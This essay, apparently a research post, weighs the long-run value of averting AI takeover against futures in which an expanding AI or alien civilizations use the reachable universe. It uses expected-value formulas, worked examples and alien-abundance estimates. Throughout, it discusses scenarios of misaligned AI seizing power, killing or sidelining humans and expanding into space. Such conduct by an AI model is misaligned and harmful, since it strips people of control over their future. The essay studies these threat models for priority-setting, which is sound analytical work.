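# Is averting AI takeover good if AI successors or alien civilizations would otherwise fill the future?

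## What does the question ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. In theory, the largest reason to prevent one concerns the very long run. Civilization could last for billions of years and spread to an enormous number of stars, so a takeover might mean losing nearly all the good that could come from Earth. But the size of that loss depends on what would happen to the stars instead. The AI might build its own civilization, or aliens might arrive. If either outcome would be worth something, averting a takeover gains less than the simple argument implies, and possibly much less.

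### The argument from the size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the simple argument. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to hold about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). An advanced civilization might surround each star with computers that run on its light and perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at any one time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that doesn't rely on simulated minds. With ten billion biological humans around each star, delay would still forgo more than ten trillion lives per second.

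Bostrom concluded from this that preventing catastrophe matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe that permanently stops expansion loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom could say that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom calls these catastrophes existential risks, meaning outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, writers now mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from late expansion.

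In the sum, every star that Earth's civilization fails to use goes unused. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that the Virgo Supercluster is only a small part of what a civilization could colonize, and that the larger the region considered, the less certain one can be that nobody from elsewhere will have settled parts of it first. He gave this as a reason to do the sum for a modest region, and it is a good one, but he did not discuss in the footnote what the other civilization would do with its stars.

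The argument as people use it today concerns a region much bigger than a supercluster. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away so fast that a ship leaving now would never arrive at most of them, even at nearly the speed of light. The part that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to is called the reachable universe. People disagree about whether anyone else would claim it. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), the researcher Maxime Riché challenges Bostrom directly on the grounds that others might, and proposes two hypotheses to test. The first is that expansionist civilizations, which spread through space and keep what they reach, will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity joins them. The second is that humanity's civilization would do about as much good with a given amount of resources as the others would. If both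 hold, little is lost if humanity never expands, a conclusion Riché calls the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. The same piece quotes a reply by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the region we could affect.

### Takeover and extinction are different events

AI takeover might cause human extinction, but either could happen without the other, though people often discuss takeover as a way for humanity to go extinct.

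*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as an outcome in which misaligned AIs hold effectively all power and did not get it through deals with humans that they largely kept. Misaligned AIs are those whose aims differ from what their builders wanted. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone. The *Notes* gives an estimate, which it describes as low-effort and very speculative, that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living and would cause literal extinction about 25% of the time. Roughly 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial growth, as the AIs boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. About 5 more come from the fighting or killing that secures the takeover, and about 4 from AIs with an active motive to kill people.

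The industrial part would be higher if sparing humans took more time or resources. Sparing them would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually hold, so a very faint motive to keep humans alive could be enough. One commenter on the *Notes* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and that an AI which slightly likes having humans around may like other uses of a galaxy more. The reply was that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and that an AI could have similar motives. That is possible, but the commenter doubted whether AIs made by trial-and-error training would have such motives, and the human example does not settle that.

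Commenters on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, made different guesses. The philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that humanity survives the century, if AI disempowers it, above 50% and maybe at 80% or more. Tristan Katz found the arguments that extinction is the most likely result quite compelling. Linch thought that a takeover would kill either very few people or almost everyone, in which case almost no actual takeover would match an average of one half.

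Human survival, though, determines little about the long-run future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, while keeping some humans alive the way humans keep giant pandas. The species would survive, but clearly not with its potential intact. In the reverse case, a pandemic or war kills everyone when no AI is able to carry on. Nobody from Earth would then settle space, at least until another species evolved the ability.

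The word "extinction" obscures all this, as a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 showed. The motion compared reducing the chance of "our" extinction with improving the futures in which "we" survive, and a footnote in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. One participant, William Kiely, pointed out that under this definition an AI could kill every human without causing extinction, as long as the AI survived. Kiely ignored the footnote and voted on the ordinary meaning. Tremlett then suggested counting a world as extinct if the AI that replaced humans had no consciousness or moral value. Owen Cotton-Barratt disliked building a moral judgement into the definition, and asked what would follow if a small component of the AI system did have value.

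### Four futures

Cotton-Barratt's worry goes away if one first asks who controls the resources of the reachable universe and only afterwards how good the result is. Four answers to the question of control cover most of the debate:

- In a **human-directed future**, humans, or successors they chose, decide how to use the resources. The successors may well be digital.
- In an **AI-run future**, misaligned AI from Earth decides. Humans may or may not still exist.
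- In an **alien-run future**, civilizations from elsewhere, or the AI they built, use what Earth's civilization would have used.
- In an **empty future**, nobody does.

A takeover by an expanding AI leads to the second of these. Such an AI has reasons to expand whatever its aims, since more energy and matter help with nearly any project, and expansion may take relatively little energy. MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it. MacAskill also thinks, without much confidence, that a settled star system is more likely than not to be easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever arrives first would tend to stay, and an expanding AI would plausibly keep aliens out of the region just as an expanding humanity would.

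In the 2026 comments, MacAskill went further and wrote that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, "AI still takes to the stars". He estimated a less than 1% chance that anything before 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading through space. A commenter named Jari asked whether this estimate accounts for mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and destructive technologies that nobody has invented yet. The AIs that take over might also not want to expand, perhaps because they dislike change. The *Notes* grant this, but add that if several AIs share power, one that wants rapid growth is enough for expansion to happen, unless the others agree to prevent it or fight it. If no AI expands, either aliens will settle the stars or nobody will.

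It is easy to forget that AI takeover need not leave the future empty. *Better Futures* begins by listing human extinction and AI takeover together as "roughly zero-value" futures. MacAskill is more careful in a later essay in the series, arguing that anyone who thinks takeover is bad for the long run must believe the AI's civilization would be worse than the human one, not just that civilization is better than nothing. MacAskill suspects that most readers do believe this, but sees no strong reason to be confident about it while professing ignorance about, say, whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better distant future. In both cases, a near-term event changes who shapes civilization, and one has to judge which outcome is better.

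### How to compare them

The value of averting a takeover is a difference: how good things would be without the takeover, minus how good they would be with it. The second part is the counterfactual, what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Since nobody knows which future would follow in either case, the usual method is to compute an expected value. One multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone has usable probabilities here, a difficulty that goes by the name of complex cluelessness.)

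MacAskill's treatment of extinction shows how much the value of preventing a catastrophe can depend on what would happen otherwise. Suppose humans die out but most other mammals survive. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilization, and around 50% likely that aliens would settle this part of space if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are exactly 50%, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would do as well as humanity, preventing extinction is then worth a quarter of what it would be worth if the future would otherwise be empty. MacAskill also gives a 75% reduction as an illustration. If an expanding AI took over, the chance of an empty future would be close to zero, so the value of preventing the takeover depends almost entirely on how good the AI's civilization would be.

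Relative value is the worth of a future per unit of resources, on a scale where a human-directed future is 1 and an empty one is 0. If AI-run futures have a relative value of 0.3, a galaxy controlled by AI produces on average 30% of the good it would produce under human control. The 1 is the expected value of human-directed futures, including the dictatorships and the wasted ones, and it is far below the value of the best possible future. MacAskill thinks a future in which humanity survives will on average be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. An AI-run or alien-run future could therefore in principle score above 1, or below 0 if its suffering outweighed everything good in it.

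Most people in this debate judge futures by an impartial, scope-sensitive standard. Impartial means that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it and whenever they live, so AIs and aliens count too if they have welfare. On a standard that counted only humans, an alien-run future would be worth nothing by definition. Scope-sensitive means that twice as many good lives are about twice as good. Utilitarians think this way, but Bostrom pointed out that the argument from the future's size needs much less than utilitarianism. One can value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that at least a significant part of the good keeps adding up as the numbers grow and that one doesn't discount it too heavily for being far in the future. One doesn't have to believe in objective moral facts either. MacAskill suggests that people who don't can read "good" as whatever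 they would prefer after ideal reflection, though it then matters a great deal whose reflection it is.

Some theories of value are not scope-sensitive. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses theories on which total value levels off as welfare grows, so that a hundred billion people living wonderful lives might already achieve much of the value that is possible. If value levels off that early, the remaining galaxies add little, and it matters less who gets them.

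The main alternative to the impartial standard is a person-affecting view, on which what counts is chiefly the interests of people who already exist. This view gives a reason to avert takeover that holds whether or not aliens or AI civilizations would use the future well. A takeover might kill half of the people alive today, and they would not benefit if someone else made good use of the Virgo Supercluster. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) returns to the view and explicitly sets aliens aside as an "arcane" matter. The stakes for each person are far higher in this paper, because AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and goes well might raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. But the same figures can also favor taking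 large risks. Given a choice between launching such an AI at once and never having it, people alive today gain expected years of life by launching so long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42. A delay so long that they die of old age first would therefore also be a disaster for them.

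## How does the value of averting a takeover depend on what happens instead?

A first calculation needs three numbers. The first two, m and a, are the values of an AI-run future and an alien-run future, on a scale where a human-directed future is 1 and an empty one is 0. The third is the alien share, s. If Earth's civilization never expands, aliens eventually take a fraction s of the resources it would have used, and nobody uses the rest. The unused part adds no value, so that future is worth s × a.

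Subtracting the worth of one future from that of another gives three gains:

- If humans stay in control where a misaligned AI would have taken over and expanded, the gain is 1 − m.
- If humans survive and expand where they would have died out with nobody from Earth to replace them, the gain is 1 − s·a.
- If nobody from Earth expands where a misaligned AI would have, the gain is s·a − m.

The last case, containment, would occur if, for example, a fail-safe shut down a misaligned AI before it launched any spacecraft, but too late for humanity to recover. The formula would be the same if a nuclear war destroyed civilization before anyone built the AI, so it counts only the long-run use of resources, not the people who would die.

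The value of containment equals the gain from averting takeover minus the gain from averting extinction. Averting takeover is therefore worth more than averting extinction only if s·a is greater than m, meaning that aliens would do more good with the part they took than the AI would do with all of it.

The formulas also leave out anything good or bad that happens in the solar system this century. That is a reasonable simplification on a scope-sensitive standard. Commenting on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the post that introduced the March 2025 debate on extinction, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that civilization will get nearly all of its resources through self-replicating space probes. The value of the future then depends on whether anyone launches the probes and what the probes fill the universe with.

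### Why aliens cancel out when the choice is between humans and AI

The gain from averting takeover, 1 − m, contains neither s nor a because humans and an expanding AI would fill the same space. Suppose ships from Earth would reach a galaxy in three billion years, and alien ships would reach it a billion years later. The aliens would find the galaxy already occupied, whether humans or an AI had sent the ships from Earth. They would get other galaxies, closer to them, in both cases. Since the aliens end up with the same territory whoever runs Earth's civilization, their contribution cancels when the value of one future is subtracted from that of the other.

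So two people who agree about m should put the same relative value on averting takeover, even if one thinks the universe is full of admirable aliens and the other thinks it is empty. This is easy to miss because aliens do weaken the case for preventing extinction, which people often confuse with takeover.

The cancellation is only approximate, because an AI might start expanding earlier or later than humans would have, and so reach slightly more or fewer galaxies. But as Bostrom's argument about delay showed, a few decades make little difference to a process that takes billions of years, and there is no obvious reason why either would build much faster ships than the other.

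If aliens will already hold most of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth arrives, Earth's civilization has less to win or lose, and all three gains shrink by the same factor. The alien share covers only the territory that Earth's civilization would have reached first.

Human survival isn't a separate term in 1 − m either. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expecting a takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. This seems right for the long run, since whatever the survivors keep is already counted in m and is likely to be a tiny part of the total.

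### Two worked examples

A commenter on an early Effective Altruism Forum post about aliens and existential risk calculated how much more it matters to prevent an AI takeover than to prevent extinction. The commenter took s to be about 0.7, based on a simulation of how civilizations spread, and assumed that aliens would do as well as humans (a = 1) and that the AI's future would be worth nothing (m = 0). The second column of the table uses these figures. The third uses a lower value for aliens (a = 0.7) and a higher one for AI (m = 0.2), both of which are only illustrations.

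| Gain | s = 0.7, a = 1, m = 0 | s = 0.7, a = 0.7, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averting takeover, 1 − m | 1 | 0.8 |
| Averting extinction, 1 − s·a | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Containment, s·a − m | 0.7 | 0.29 |

On the commenter's assumptions, extinction loses 30% of the future's value, because aliens would replace the other 70%, while a takeover loses all of it. Averting takeover is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times as much as averting extinction. The commenter added that the ratio would be lower for anyone who values aliens less than humans or sees some value in the AI's future, and higher for anyone who thinks the AI's future would be worse than nothing. In the other example, the ratio is lower, at about 1.6.

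Stein-Perlman also thinks, in a claim he labelled controversial, that the best possible use of resources is wildly better than anything a civilization would do without really aiming at goodness. If so, a future's value depends almost entirely on the share of its resources that goes to something near that best use. The numbers in the example above would then fit a case where humans use 10% of their resources this way on average, aliens 7% and misaligned AI 2%. Relative to humans, that gives a = 0.7 and m = 0.2, even though all three would waste most of their resources.

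Containment breaks even when s·a = m, which means the share of resources aliens would take (s) equals m ÷ a. With a = 0.7 and m = 0.2, that share is about 29%. If aliens would take less, the long-run outcome is better if the misaligned AI expands than if nobody from Earth does, because the AI would put the whole region to some use. If they would take more, it is better to leave the region to them. If the AI's civilization would be better than the aliens', m ÷ a is above 1, and containment makes things worse whatever share aliens would take.

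Averting takeover is a gain whenever m is below 1, with no such threshold. Someone can therefore be quite unsure whether containment does good or harm and still not doubt that human control would be better than AI control.

MacAskill's example of extinction is a version of 1 − s·a that also allows for the chance that another species on Earth could rebuild civilization before any aliens arrive. If that is likely, the future after extinction is worth more than s·a, so preventing extinction gains less than 1 − s·a.

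The formula also multiplies two averages, which is safe only if the share aliens take is uncorrelated with how well they use it. Suppose it is equally likely that aliens take everything and use it at a relative value of 0.4, or that they take 40% and use it at a relative value of 1. Both averages are 0.7, so their product is 0.49, but the future is worth 0.4 in each case. This could easily matter in practice, since the civilizations that take the most might do so because they care about little else.

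### Is rogue AI worse than other catastrophes?

The forum post that prompted the commenter's sum argued that aliens give a reason to focus on AI over other dangers. In a follow-up comment, its author imagined one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies, each able to reach its own hundred and those of its neighbours. If a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster wipes out humanity, a neighbour can eventually settle our hundred galaxies and do something worthwhile there. If a rogue AI takes over, it settles them itself, turns them into something like paperclips and keeps the neighbours out. The AI therefore prevents both what humans would have done there and what aliens would have done in their place. In the terms used here, containment has positive value because s·a is greater than m.

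In the 2025 debate, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave an example with the same structure. He asked Tremlett to consider misaligned AIs that keep most humans alive but whose own preferences have roughly no value. He suggested that this could still be somewhat worse for the long run than if something had wiped out life on Earth earlier, if aliens were about 50% likely to be able to settle most of the region and shared human preferences substantially more than the AIs did. Greenblatt offered the case to test the debate's definition of extinction, and he assumed the 50% figure rather than forecasting it. The case still shows that an outcome with more human survivors can be worse over the long run.

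The main objection to the early post was that an AI catastrophe need not produce an AI that expands. In the classic story, a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then spreads through space to gather resources. In other accounts, AI systems cause a disaster without any single agent ever being in charge, and it is hard to tell whether anything would then keep aliens out. The objector agreed that a superintelligent agent seems likely to acquire resources, but would not assign more than 90% probability to any particular feature of the world after an AI catastrophe.

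Let e be the chance that an AI expands after taking over, and assume that aliens eventually get their usual share if it doesn't. A takeover is then worth e·m + (1 − e)·s·a, so aliens no longer cancel out completely. On the original commenter's figures, with e at 90%, a takeover is worth 0.07 and averting it gains 0.93. With e at 50%, the gain is 0.65, still more than twice the 0.3 from averting extinction. Takeover becomes equivalent to extinction only as e approaches zero. MacAskill thinks that AI expands into space in essentially every such case, so he would put e near 100%, but raising it from 90% hardly changes the result.

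Another reader of the post observed that no expanding AI from elsewhere seems to have reached us, and took this as slight evidence that Earth won't produce one either. But no expanding aliens seem to have reached us either, so if the absence of arrivals is a reason to lower e, it is probably a reason to lower s as well. These changes have opposite effects, since a lower e makes takeover more like extinction, while a lower s makes extinction worse.

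Tabarrok (2022) later made a bolder argument in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, but overlooked the difference between the two events. The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it also destroys all future generations. Tabarrok replied that if alien life is common and its welfare counts as much as ours, aliens would fill the future anyway and the last step would lose its special importance.

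One commenter objected that before any aliens arrived, the solar system alone could hold far more value than Earth does now. Bostrom's figures support this, implying about 10²⁵ simulated minds around a single star, more than a quadrillion times the present human population. Extinction could therefore still be by far the worst of Parfit's outcomes even if aliens took nearly everything else. Another commenter answered that the choice is between preventing extinction and other ways to improve the long-run future, not between preventing extinction and doing nothing. A tenfold fall in the value of preventing extinction could then change which work comes first. Both are right. Extinction would be a vast loss even if only the solar system were at stake, but how to divide effort depends on the ratio between the gains from preventing extinction and the gains from other work.

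Tabarrok concluded that the discovery of aliens should make people more willing to gamble on powerful technologies, including AI and biotechnology. This holds for biotechnology, since an engineered plague would leave the galaxies free for aliens, but not for an AI that would expand. Aliens would then have the same share of the future whether humans or the AI expanded, so they wouldn't offset any of the loss from a takeover.

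### What the calculation leaves out

Each formula assumes that averting a takeover prevents it permanently, but AI might still take over later. If q is the chance of that, averting the present takeover gains roughly (1 − q)(1 − m). With m at 0.2 and q at 50%, the gain is 0.4 instead of 0.8.

In the least favourable version, the danger never fades. Suppose every century carries a 10% risk of takeover, an AI-run future is worth nothing, and each century that humans get through is equally valuable. Humans can then expect to get through nine centuries. Removing the risk for this century only raises that number to ten. At a risk of 20% per century, it rises from four to five. In both cases, removing the risk for one century adds one expected century, which is far from an astronomical gain.

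Many people expect the danger to fall sharply at some point. One reason they give is space settlement, since a single disaster can't easily strike many distant worlds. Toby Ord makes an exception for misaligned AI, which he thinks will probably hit every planet if it hits one. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad's doubts that the danger will ever fall enough, questions this exception because AI would have to be transmitted from world to world. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and a distribution of resources indefinitely. If that happened under human direction, q could also be small.

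The chance of a later takeover further weakens the case for preventing extinction from other causes, and by even more. People who survive a pandemic may later build a misaligned AI. If they do so with probability p, the gain from saving them is 1 − p(1 − m) − s·a. On the commenter's figures, this gain is zero when p is 30%, because survival offers a 70% chance of a human-directed future, and after extinction aliens would produce 70% of the value anyway. With the more moderate figures, the gain is still 0.27. I would not put much weight on the zero, because it depends on aliens being as good as humans and leaves out the billions of people the pandemic would kill.

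Human direction may also go badly, and some ways of averting a takeover lead to futures well below the average that the formulas set at 1. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* discusses the case in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. Forethought argues that AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, since humans fall far short of those standards and current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. It concedes that future systems will get much more training for economic output, which could make them less nice. The argument also compares typical AIs with typical humans, but those that seize power are hardly typical of either group. If a human dictatorship is worth h on the same scale, then preventing an AI takeover by handing one person control gains h − m, which could be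 negative.

Humans could also lose control without any takeover to avert. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could replace human labour and thinking little by little in the economy, culture and government, weakening voting, consumer choice and other ways people control these systems. Stopping every AI coup would not prevent this. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups may split the resources, and humans and AIs might do the same. If humans got 40% and AIs 60%, and m were 0.2, the future would be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, about halfway between the two outcomes that the formula compares.

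Finally, whoever arrives first may not keep the space, since MacAskill's tentative guess that defence is easier than conquest could be wrong. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines among the things that could destroy even an established galactic civilization, because they could travel at close to the speed of light, multiply without limit and eliminate any life they found. Suppose aliens eventually reach a fraction s of the region, win each contest there with probability w, and use the space they win as well as they would have if it had been empty. Averting takeover then gains (1 − m)(1 − s·w). With s = 0.7, m = 0.2 and w = 0.5, that is 0.52, compared with 0.8 if aliens never won.

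The case for containment weakens more if aliens could conquer space that an AI had already settled. With a at 0.7 as before, even odds of conquest cut the gain from containment from 0.29 to about 0.12. If the aliens always won, containment would make the outcome worse by 0.06. They would get their 70% with or without containment, and an uncontained AI would make at least some use of the 30% they never reach.

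## How much of the space would aliens take if Earth's civilization never expanded?

The alien share, s, cancels out when we compare humans with an AI that expands, but the gains from averting extinction and from containment both depend on it. Estimates range from under 1% to about 90%. Part of that spread comes from astronomy, and much of the rest comes from a philosophical dispute over what we can infer from our own existence.

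### Why an empty sky doesn't settle the matter

The fact that nobody has seen any aliens is only weak evidence that s is close to zero, because s depends on who arrives over the next tens of billions of years. Even present-day aliens could be out there unseen. Telescopes show a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, and aliens could have settled it at any time since.

Fast expansion makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to see the aliens coming. Suppose they set out towards us from that galaxy at 80% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, their light takes a billion years to get here and their ships take 1.25 billion, so anyone on Earth has 250 million years to see them before they arrive. At 99% of the speed of light, that falls to about 10 million years. Once the aliens arrive, they control the region, and a species like ours probably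 never evolves here to look for them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) concludes that if aliens expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, we are less likely to see them than not.

Civilizations that stay at home may also exist without our having heard from them. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models the chance that we would have received an alien signal since the space age began. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was under 42%, and it fell below 6% if other planets need about as long as Earth did to produce a technological species. The nearest civilizations that span many galaxies, if any exist, could be around a billion light years away, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

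Some expansion might also be hard to see at any distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that observations of the sky rule out civilizations that harvest whole galaxies much more firmly than they rule out machines that spread quietly. This doesn't clearly raise s, though, because s measures resources used, and quiet machines could reach many stars while leaving most of their resources unused.

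We can tell from the sky that expansionist civilizations can't be very common. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) assumes that every galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching an expansion, which then spreads at a constant speed. If expansions could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion would be enough. Since nobody seems to have taken our galaxy, the true rate is probably not much higher than that.

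In Kipping's formula, the share of the universe that aliens take is also very sensitive to their launch rate. The fraction left untaken is e^(−X), where X is proportional to the launch rate. At the rate that fills half the universe, X is about 0.7. At ten times that rate aliens hold 99.9% of the universe, and at a tenth of it they hold only 7%. Unless the rate falls in a fairly narrow band, the universe is nearly full or nearly empty. An estimate that aliens would take 64% of our territory is therefore mostly an average over very different universes, few of which may have a share near 64%.

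### The case that we are alone

People usually estimate the number of alien civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts and the time for which a civilization stays detectable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a made-up example to show that using a single best guess for each factor can make an empty galaxy seem much less likely than it is. The example has nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 of them and has essentially no chance of holding none. Drawing the nine factors at random instead leaves the galaxy empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

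The real uncertainties are far larger. For the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, Sandberg and colleagues used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before counting our failure to detect other civilizations as evidence, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. That evidence raises the figure for the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and the figure for the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The highest figures assume that any earlier civilization could have settled the whole galaxy.

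A critic who re-ran the model found that the result depends almost entirely on those 50 orders of magnitude. When the critic took the range for the origin of life from published estimates, like the ranges for the other factors, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%. The critic is right to warn about this dependence. But nobody knows how life began, and the published estimates are mostly guesses, so the narrower published range needs defending at least as much as the wide one.

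Some recent work uses life's early appearance on Earth to estimate how readily life starts elsewhere. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new date of 4.2 billion years ago for the last common ancestor of all living things and got odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, reached a probability above 91% by a different method. The standard worry is that life's early start on Earth reflects a selection effect. If intelligence takes some four billion years to evolve and a planet stays habitable for only five or six, every intelligent species will find that life began early on its planet, however rarely that happens. Kipping's odds allow for this. Even so, Earth-like planets may be rare, as Kipping notes, and intelligence may be rare even where life is common.

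*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) raises a different challenge. It sets a lower limit on the equation and finds that this considerably weakens the case that we are alone in the observable universe. I expect the limit to affect the extremely low values most, since they produce most of the empty universes in the 2018 model.

### Does our existence show that life is common?

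Sandberg and colleagues drew no special conclusion from the fact that we exist, but many philosophers think one should. The self-indication assumption favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us would exist if they were true. Suppose two theories otherwise look equally plausible, but civilizations like ours arise a thousand times as often on the first as on the second. The assumption then makes the first theory a thousand times as likely. Finding a civilization on a distant planet chosen at random would be strong evidence that civilizations are common, and on this view finding one on Earth is too.

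The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some group, called a reference class. In a big enough universe, someone will exist even if life is very rare, so our existence is little evidence about whether life is rare or common. However, the results can change depending on whether the reference class is all humans, all intelligent species or all conscious beings, and it is hard to decide which to use.

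Self-indication has a well-known problem, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) restate in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. It leads to the "presumptuous philosopher", who strongly favours theories with huge populations simply because they offer more chances to have been born. They propose multiplying the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists, which rises with the population, by the probability that you are that person out of everyone there is, which falls with it. The two effects cancel, so someone born in Wales learns something about the proportion of people who are Welsh, but nothing directly about how many people there are.

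If that is right, this reason to expect a crowded universe disappears. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out life being rare. Their method still needs a reference class. They argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but their argument is intuitive, and they leave the formal theory for later.

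### Finnveden's calculation

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden worked out what self-indication implies for s. The main unknown is f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an expansionist civilization. It is the product of the probabilities that life starts, that it becomes intelligent, and that the intelligent species settles other galaxies. For the first probability, Finnveden took the very wide distribution from Sandberg and colleagues and lowered its median, so that life would be rare unless later steps in the calculation raised the estimate. Finnveden let the second range from one in a thousand to 1 and the third from one in ten thousand to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely.

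Finnveden then applied the self-indication update by multiplying the probability of each combination by the first two chances, because the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to them. The update leaves out the third chance because any expansion would come after our present stage, so it doesn't affect how many civilizations reach that stage.

Self-indication alone would favour civilizations being almost as common as planets, but the fact that none have reached us limits how common they are likely to be. Suppose ships from n planets could have reached the Milky Way by now, and each planet had probability f of producing a civilization that sent them. The chance that none did is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when f is far below 1/n but only about 0.005% when f is ten times 1/n. Self-indication therefore favours higher values of f only up to about 1/n. If every tenfold range of f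 starts out equally likely, the most favoured value is 1/n, at which we would expect about one expansionist civilization to have reached us already.

To find n, Finnveden needed the rate at which planets formed, the time a civilization takes to appear (4.55 billion years on average, as on Earth) and the speed of the ships (80% of the speed of light, with stops to accelerate again). The assumption about ships draws on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which argued that a civilization spanning many stars could launch ships to the whole reachable universe with modest resources, and that ships from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. The exact speed matters little if ships can keep accelerating. Ships twice as fast could have reached us from eight times the volume, so f must be eight times lower to explain why none came. But later aliens could also cover eight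 times the volume, which cancels the effect of the lower f.

Finnveden then simulated the spread of civilizations from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, using 100,000 points to stand for some 400 billion galaxies, and compared the arrival times with those of ships leaving Earth now. On average, aliens already hold 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's ships get there. Of the remaining 5%, aliens would eventually take 64% if nobody from Earth did, and 36% would stay empty. (Finnveden's summary gives rounder figures of about 70% and 30%.)

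If Earth's civilization never expanded, aliens would take 64% of the space it would otherwise have taken. In a reachable universe of 1,000 galaxies, Earth's civilization would take 50 if it expanded. If it never did, aliens would take 32 of those and leave 18 empty. The other 95% of the reachable universe, which Earth's civilization would not get even if it expanded, only shrinks all the gains by the same factor of 20. Finnveden thought this loss hardly mattered for choosing priorities, since estimates of the size of the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

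The 64% estimate depends on Finnveden's assumptions. It fell to 49% when planets and civilizations were assumed to form early, and rose to 81% when both were assumed to form late. If ships can't accelerate again on the way, it is 51%. Replying to a reader who trusted only the rough magnitude of f, Finnveden expressed little confidence in f itself but was willing to believe that the share was between 30% and 95%. The main doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible at all and whether life might have become much more common quite suddenly, perhaps because sterilizing explosions called gamma-ray bursts grew rarer.

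Maxime Riché has pointed out that Finnveden's timing makes humanity a relative latecomer. Fewer rival civilizations arise after a latecomer, so more of the space it could have taken would stay empty if it never expanded. If we were by far the first in our region, aliens would take about 98% of our space in this model.

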